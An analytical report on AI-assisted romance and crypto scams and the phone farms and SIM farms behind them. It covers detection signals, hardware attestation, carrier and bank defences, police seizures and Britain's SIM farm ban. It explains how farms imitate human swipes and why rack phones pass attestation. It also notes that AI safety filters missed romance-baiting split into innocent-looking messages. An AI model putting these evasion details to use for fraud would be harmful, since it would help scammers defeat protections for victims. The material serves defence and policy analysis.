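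The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* adds that the operations with AI links had 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89 for the others. They may have reached more people, as the article concludes, but the figures don't show its other conclusion, that they were more persuasive. Chainalysis would need to know how many people each operation contacted to measure that. If both groups operated for equally long, nine times as many transfers and 4.5 times the revenue would mean that each transfer to an AI-linked operation brought in about half as much as a transfer to the others.

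The comparison doesn't show that AI caused the difference in revenue. Investment Executive explains that Chainalysis identified the first group from known scammers who had bought AI tools with cryptocurrency. Large, successful operations have more money to spend on such tools and more victims to use them on, so the first group may have been earning more before it bought any AI.

The second group probably also contains many AI users. A scammer who uses a free chatbot, pays by card or runs a downloaded model makes no blockchain payment to an AI seller, and all 34 scam workers whom researchers asked about AI said they used ChatGPT. If AI does increase revenue, these hidden users would make the difference between the groups look smaller than it is. The purchases also include face-swap and deepfake software, so the difference can't be credited to chatbots alone.

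FBI complaints don't show a consistent link between AI and larger losses. Romance complaints that mentioned AI had an average loss of about $30,400, 24% below the average for all romance complaints. But investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI had an average loss of about $145,100, compared with $118,500 for all investment fraud complaints. These figures measure losses per complaint rather than revenue per operation, and they depend on victims noticing that AI was used, so they neither confirm nor contradict the Chainalysis result.

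Chainalysis could better test the effect of AI by following the same operations over time. If their revenue rose after they bought AI tools, while revenue at similar operations that bought none stayed flat, AI would be a much more likely cause. The purchase dates are already on the blockchain, although hidden AI use would still make the comparison less reliable.

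## How phone farms are detected and shut down

A scam that starts on a phone farm has to get past several defences before anyone loses money. The dating app can check the phone, the mobile carrier can study how its SIM cards are used, a platform can warn the person receiving the messages, and a bank can hold the payment. Police can also seize the equipment. Defences can hurt the operator even if they miss some accounts. A farm that needs 12 paying victims a month to break even will lose money if defences reduce the number to eight. But every defence also catches some honest people, who far outnumber scammers.

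### Signs of a farm device

Elizen and colleagues describe three signs that a phone belongs to a farm. The first is a mismatch between the screen dimensions it reports and its real ones, which occurred on a phone in their kit when it was running in the farm. The second is a helper app with the accessibility access that farm scripts need. The third is automated scrolling. Basic anti-bot software looks for perfectly straight swipes, so the scrolling app in the kit draws curves and varies its timing to resemble a human thumb.

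The researchers give no error rate for any of these signs, but it is possible to work out where each would fail.

| Sign | Farm devices it would miss | Honest users it could flag |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong screen size | Devices that report the expected size | People with folding phones, external displays or unusual display settings |
| Helper app with accessibility access | Devices that the operator controls in another way | People who use screen readers or voice control |
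| Machine-made swipes | Scripts that imitate a thumb well, and accounts that a person runs by hand | People who use assistive devices to scroll |

Acting on the second sign carries the greatest risk of harm. A dating app that banned everyone with an active accessibility service would shut out many blind users to catch some phone farms.

Groups of accounts give stronger evidence than single phones. One phone with an odd screen size means little, but twenty new accounts whose phones all report the same wrong size and run the same helper app are much harder to explain innocently. An operator can weaken this evidence by mixing phone models, but then has to maintain scripts for each model.

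### Why a real phone in a rack passes attestation

Hardware attestation is a cryptographic proof that a device is genuine. On a modern Android phone, it works roughly like this:

1. The app's server sends the phone a random number.
2. A protected part of the phone's hardware produces a statement about the phone, including whether it is running approved software. It signs the statement and the random number with a secret key.
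3. The phone returns the signed statement, along with certificates that trace the key back to a trusted company.
4. The server checks the signature and certificates. It also checks the random number, which stops an attacker from reusing an old answer.

Emulators and cloud phones that exist only as software on a server should fail hardware attestation because they lack the key built into a physical phone. Attestation can also expose a phone whose owner has modified the operating system to report a false model.

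A salvaged phone board can pass attestation without its screen, battery and casing because the protected hardware is on the board. The operator doesn't need to modify Android, because farm scripts can work through its accessibility features. Attestation establishes that the phone is genuine and its software approved, which is true of many phones in a rack, but it can't establish who is using the phone or how many others are plugged in beside it.

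Attestation can still make a farm more expensive. If a platform requires it and allows one account per phone, an operator who wants 1,000 accounts has to spend $50,000 on boards, at HUMAN's price of $50 each. If the platform allows five accounts per phone, the cost falls to $10,000. If it can also recognise a phone it has banned, the operator has to replace the board after each ban. The same rule could lock out someone who unknowingly buys a banned phone second-hand.

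A platform could also require recent security updates. That would exclude many farm boards, which are often several generations old, but it would also exclude people who can't afford a newer phone. People who install an alternative operating system for privacy may fail attestation too.

### Finding SIM farms from network signals

Every SIM card has to identify itself to the mobile network, which gives carriers information that dating apps lack. But a SIM farm contains real cards with real numbers. Yaling Yang, an engineering professor who leads a project to find these farms, told Virginia Tech (2026) that "from the network's point of view, everything looks legitimate".

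Her team is working with GSMA Foundry, the innovation programme of the mobile operators' trade association. Carriers guard their customers' data and their own commercial secrets, so outside researchers can't easily study real traffic. The team is therefore building a digital twin, a detailed simulation of a mobile network, to run imitation SIM farms and test ways to find them.

GSMA (2026) lists four kinds of evidence that the detection software will use:

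- how a device uses the radio connection and how the network schedules its transmissions;
- unusual patterns in signalling, the control messages that devices exchange with the network;
- the timing and volume of data sessions;
- connections between SIM cards, such as cards that behave alike.

The last of these could be especially useful, because an operator who can make one card behave like an ordinary customer's will find it harder to make 500 cards in one room behave like unrelated customers'. A carrier would still have to distinguish those cards from the phones in a crowded hotel or a company's delivery trackers.

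The project's public accounts don't include a detection or error rate. GSMA says the simulation will let the team measure false positives, meaning honest customers whom the software wrongly flags. The team showed initial findings at an industry conference in Barcelona in March, and GSMA's *Scam Bot Detection* (2026) says the partners planned a trial with a North American operator during 2026. That trial should be more informative than the simulation, which can include only the kinds of farm the researchers think to model.

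Help Net Security reports that the carriers AT&T in the United States and Three in Britain already stop mobile proxies from making a connection appear to come from a different operating system. This makes the traffic easier for websites to assess, but phone farms can keep running.

### Timing a SIM card's answer

*SigN* (Kouam, Viana and colleagues, 2025) studies SIM boxes, which pass internet calls to the mobile network through many SIM cards. Earlier detection methods looked in call records for cards that made many calls, received few and never moved. These methods averaged 94.5% accuracy in published tests, but newer SIM boxes can imitate human calling habits. Some keep the cards in one place and link them over the internet to radio equipment elsewhere, so a card seems to move.

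Keeping a SIM card in a different building from its phone causes a delay. When a phone joins a 4G network, the network sends it a challenge that only its SIM card can answer. The card in an ordinary phone receives the challenge almost instantly, but if the card is in another building, the challenge and the answer have to cross the internet.

Kouam and colleagues measured the delay on their own 4G network, inside an enclosure that blocked outside signals.

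| Equipment | Average time to answer the challenge |
|---|---|
| Nine phone models | 58 to 85 milliseconds |
| Two SIM boxes, cards inside the device | 71 and 72 milliseconds |
| The same two SIM boxes, cards held elsewhere | 1,640 and 2,123 milliseconds |

Manufacturers could build faster SIM boxes, but Kouam and colleagues estimate that a remote SIM card would always need at least two round trips over the internet. At a typical 57.4 milliseconds each, these trips would add about 115 milliseconds, bringing the total delay to roughly 186 milliseconds. The researchers also drove an ordinary phone more than 80 kilometres around the Paris region and recorded 2,287 connections to the network. Most delays were short, but a few were around 200 milliseconds. One slow response is therefore weak evidence of a SIM box, so the researchers recommend that carriers test each device several times a day.

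The paper's claim of near-perfect accuracy goes beyond its evidence. A statistical test showed that average delays for phones and remote SIM boxes almost certainly differ, but it didn't measure how many individual customers a real carrier would wrongly flag. Measuring that would require testing the method on a live network.

The method would also miss most phone farms. A SIM box with its cards inside answered as quickly as a phone, and a farm board with its own SIM card should do the same. A farm that connects by ethernet cable with home internet addresses may not use the mobile network, and its operator can buy verification codes from someone in another country.

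### What 94.5% accuracy means on a real network

SIM farm cards are rare among all SIM cards, so even a fairly accurate detector can flag mostly innocent people. Let *b* be the share of cards that belong to farms, *t* the share of those cards that the detector flags, and *f* the share of ordinary cards that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged cards that really belong to farms is

*t* × *b* / (*t* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

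Suppose a carrier has a million SIM cards, 1,000 of them in farms, and the detector classifies 94.5% of each kind correctly. It would flag 945 farm cards and 54,945 cards belonging to ordinary customers, so fewer than 2% of the flagged cards would be in farms. To raise that share to 90% while still catching 945 farm cards, the detector could wrongly flag only about 105 of the 999,000 ordinary cards, or about one in 9,500.

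A carrier that automatically disconnected every flagged card would leave tens of thousands of people without a phone. It makes more sense to use the flags to decide where to investigate, as Kouam and colleagues suggest. *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026) describes a recent British example, in which intelligence that the carrier shared with the National Crime Agency (NCA) helped investigators locate and disrupt criminal SIM farms. This was the investigation that led to eight arrests, but the results don't show how many innocent customers the carrier's methods flagged.

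### Interrupting the conversation

A dating platform has its best chance to intervene in the first few days. Elizen and colleagues found that the scammers almost always began by asking the target to move to a messaging app. This request is easy to detect, and an account that sends it to 40 people in a day is even more suspicious.

Plenty of honest people also prefer to leave a dating app once they like someone, so a warning is better than an automatic ban. If the platform is wrong, a couple loses a few seconds reading the warning, while a ban could end their relationship.

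The text of messages is less useful for detecting fraud. The AI safety filters that researchers tested failed to recognise romance-baiting because each message looked innocent on its own. A platform can combine the text with other evidence, such as the account's age and the number of people it has contacted, but only until the conversation leaves the platform.

The number of accounts a platform removes is a poor measure of how much fraud it prevents. Meta's count for 2024, for example, doesn't show how many people the accounts had already reached. An operator can replace an account for about $20, and removing a dating profile doesn't end a conversation that has moved to WhatsApp. The platform can reach those victims only by warning everyone the account wrote to that it was removed for suspected fraud. It could measure the effect of these warnings by comparing how many people later report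 losing money with and without one.

Some evidence suggests that warnings change how people respond to phone calls. GASA's *Fighting Back on Mobile Scams* (2025), an account of an anti-scam summit in London, describes a service that flagged over 150 million calls in three months. It reports that people became significantly less likely to respond, but doesn't give the size of the drop or estimate the money saved. Some of the drop may come from legitimate calls that the service flagged by mistake. Call warnings also don't help people who are targeted through WhatsApp chats.

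Ofcom, the British communications regulator, announced in July 2026 that mobile carriers must use customer reports to block known scam numbers and harmful links, and must limit how many messages pay-as-you-go SIM cards can send. Carriers were already blocking more than 600 million scam messages a year, according to Mobile News' *Ofcom orders tougher anti-scam measures for UK mobile operators*.

These rules could stop some of the "wrong number" texts that begin romance-baiting. They don't cover messages inside dating apps, and a limit on sending doesn't affect a SIM card that only receives verification codes. A sports club that texts all its members from a cheap SIM card could also reach the limit.

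### Holding the payment

By the time a bank can act, the scammer may have spent weeks winning the customer's trust. The bank's usual security checks offer little protection because the customer logs in on their own phone and wants to make the transfer.

Carriers and banks are starting to share information about fraud. GASA describes Open Gateway, a GSMA initiative that lets banks check in real time whether a call is genuine or whether someone has recently moved a customer's number to a different SIM card. This could stop a caller posing as the bank or a thief who has taken over a customer's number. The SIM check does not detect romance-baiting, because the victim still has their own number.

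A bank may notice an unusual amount or a first payment to a cryptocurrency exchange. But the small deposits and withdrawals at the start of a romance-baiting scam can look like an ordinary investment that is going well, and the bank may not know what happens to the money after it reaches the exchange.

A delay gives the customer time to talk to someone else before the money leaves. It will fail if the scammer has already persuaded the customer to expect the bank's questions and hide the real reason for the payment. It also inconveniences people buying a house or making a genuine investment.

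The same formula can show whether this is worthwhile. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments to exchanges, of which 100 are scams. Its system delays 80 of the scam payments and 1,998 (2%) of the genuine ones. If half of the 80 victims change their minds, the bank has delayed about 50 genuine payments for each victim it saves.

If each victim would have lost $40,100, the average loss in romance scam complaints to the FBI, the delays prevent about $800 in losses for each honest customer whose payment is delayed. That would justify a short delay for most people, though perhaps not a frozen account. All the rates in this example are assumptions. The most important is the share of victims who change their minds, which a bank could measure by following up on the payments it delays.

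### The New York and Latvian seizures

Police have had their largest successes against SIM equipment rather than phone racks. In September 2025, the US Secret Service dismantled an operation in New York with more than 300 servers and 100,000 SIM cards. The next month, Europol, the European Union's police agency, seized 1,200 SIM boxes and 40,000 cards in Latvia, according to da Costa.

These numbers don't directly measure accounts or victims. At five accounts per card, the Latvian cards could have verified 200,000 accounts on one platform, as well as accounts on hundreds of others. But criminals also use SIM boxes for bulk texts and calls, so a card in a seized box may never have verified an account.

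Other farms continued to operate after the New York seizure, including one in the city. In its April 2026 study, Infrawatch traced this mobile proxy farm to New York using location data hidden in a photograph of its phone racks.

The seizures could still have made verification codes scarcer. Researchers could use the Cambridge index to check whether prices rose after the Latvian operation and for how long. A brief rise would suggest that other vendors had quickly replaced the lost supply.

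### The British ban on SIM farms

Besides seizing individual farms, Britain has banned the equipment. The ban's threshold is five SIM cards in one device, according to ISPreview UK's *UK Government Confirms Europe-first Ban on SIM Farms* (2025).

After a Supreme Court ruling in 2023, the previous Conservative government consulted on a ban on SIM farms and put it in a bill. The current government reused almost the same wording in its own bill, according to The Stack's *UK moves to ban multi card SIM farms again*. That bill became law as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* when it received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026.

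The government had said that the ban would begin six months after Royal Assent. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers decide when many of its provisions start, and DWF's *Crime and Policing Act*, a law firm's guide for police, noted in July that only part of the Act was in force. Six months after Royal Assent was 29 October, which fits Jackson's report on 3 November that the ban had just taken effect.

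Possessing or supplying a SIM farm without a legitimate reason can now lead to an unlimited fine in England and Wales, or a fine of up to £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland. A supplier can also avoid liability by making adequate checks. The Home Office's *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (2026) gives guidance to the police and the public on the offences and lawful uses of devices with several SIM cards.

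The UK's ban on SIM farms mainly helps police by letting them act before anyone loses money. Possessing equipment for use in fraud was already a crime, but prosecutors had to prove that purpose. Possessing a large bank of SIM cards with no legitimate explanation can now be enough. Telco Magazine's *UK Bans SIM Farms as Vodafone Blocks 73.5M Scam Texts* quotes Nick Sharp of the NCA calling the ban "a vital tool".

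It is too early to tell whether the SIM farm ban works. Critics quoted by The Stack point out that many scam calls come from abroad, where British police can't enforce it. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the evidence behind new rules, examined the government's assessment of the SIM farm offences and three other measures in its *Crime and policing bill opinion* (2025). It rated the plans for monitoring them "very weak" and asked for specific metrics of success.

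The price of a British verification code would be a good measure of whether the ban is working. If the ban makes British SIM cards harder to use in bulk, the price should rise compared with prices in similar countries. A fall in scam texts would be harder to interpret, because Ofcom's new rules could also cause it.

The bill also proposed letting investigators ask a court to suspend domain names and IP addresses used for serious crime. Suspending a domain name could take down a fake investment platform, although the scammers can register another. Suspending an IP address is riskier if a mobile carrier's customers share it.

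### Whether the law covers phone racks and cloud phones

No law appears to ban phone racks or cloud phones by name, but the definition in Britain's SIM farm ban might cover some racks. A prosecutor could argue that a box with 20 phone boards and a SIM card in each is one device that uses 20 cards. The owner could reply that it is 20 ordinary phones sharing a power supply. The argument for applying the ban is weaker if the boards have no SIM cards and connect by ethernet.

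Cloud phones fit the definition even less well. The customer doesn't possess the equipment, which may be in another country, and a phone that exists only as software needs no SIM card.

The bill also lets the government ban other equipment. The *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), which explains the powers in the bill, says that the offences also cover "other specified articles" that help people commit fraud electronically. Ministers might be able to add phone racks to the list, but it is less clear that a rented online service would count as an article.

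Russia is also focusing on SIM equipment. In August 2026, BFM.ru's *Физлицам закроют доступ к сим-боксам* ("Private individuals to lose access to SIM boxes") reported plans to restrict who can have these devices. The restrictions wouldn't affect a farm that buys its codes elsewhere.

### Should sellers have to check their customers?

Lloyd Davies of Infrawatch told Help Net Security that the "legal grey area" around SIM farms had allowed them to grow with little disruption. Phone-farm sellers operate openly, so regulators could find them more easily than they could find individual scammers.

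A cloud-phone company could check who its customers are, keep records and respond to reports of fraud. It deals with each customer continuously and can switch off a phone at any time. Someone who sells a rack of phones loses control of it after the sale and can't know whether the buyer will use it to test apps or run fake dating profiles. The case for ongoing duties is therefore stronger for rental companies and code vendors than for hardware sellers.

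The strongest objection to a ban is that the parts have many lawful uses. Software companies test apps on racks of phones, and marketing agencies manage accounts for their clients. A ban without exceptions would also have made it illegal for HUMAN's researchers to buy and study their kit. Britain promised "adequate protections for legitimate businesses" in *Preventing the use of SIM farms for fraud*, but a small company may still have to spend time and money proving that it has a good reason.

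A ban would also be hard to enforce, because anyone can build a rack from ordinary parts and control it with free software. Cloud-phone companies can move to countries with weaker rules, although app stores and payment companies could refuse to deal with providers that ignore fraud.

Making phones more expensive wouldn't be enough to stop phone farms. If regulation doubled the price of the 25 rented phones in HUMAN's budget, the farm would cost $4,170 a month instead of $2,970. A scam that earns $250 per victim would then need 17 victims a month to break even instead of 12, while one that earns $2,764 per victim would need two in either case. Customer checks could do more by making it risky to rent phones under a real name, if sellers refuse stolen identities.

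Requiring companies that rent phones or sell codes to carry out checks therefore looks more promising than banning phone racks. It would burden lawful rack users less, and the records could help investigators connect scam accounts to the people running them.

### What people can do

If a caller or message claims to be from a bank, a company or a relative, the safest response is to end the contact and call back on a number from a separate source, such as a bank card or an existing address book. A number in the message may lead back to the scammer. People can protect themselves this way without knowing whether the message came from a phone farm, a chatbot or a trafficked worker.

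This is harder with someone whom the person knows only online, because there is no independent number to call. A video call helps less than it might seem, since scammers can fake those too. It is safer to stay on the dating platform longer and be wary of anyone who quickly insists on leaving it. Many honest people also ask to switch apps, but an early move followed by talk of investing is a good reason to stop replying.

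Before sending money to an investment platform, people should look up the company on their financial regulator's website, without using a link from a new friend. A successful small withdrawal doesn't show that the platform is genuine, and a demand for a fee before releasing the rest of the money is a strong sign of fraud.

Anyone who has already paid should contact their bank immediately, keep the messages and payment records, and report the scam to the police and the platform where it began. The bank may still be able to stop a recent transfer. Paying again to "unlock" the money will almost certainly add to the loss.
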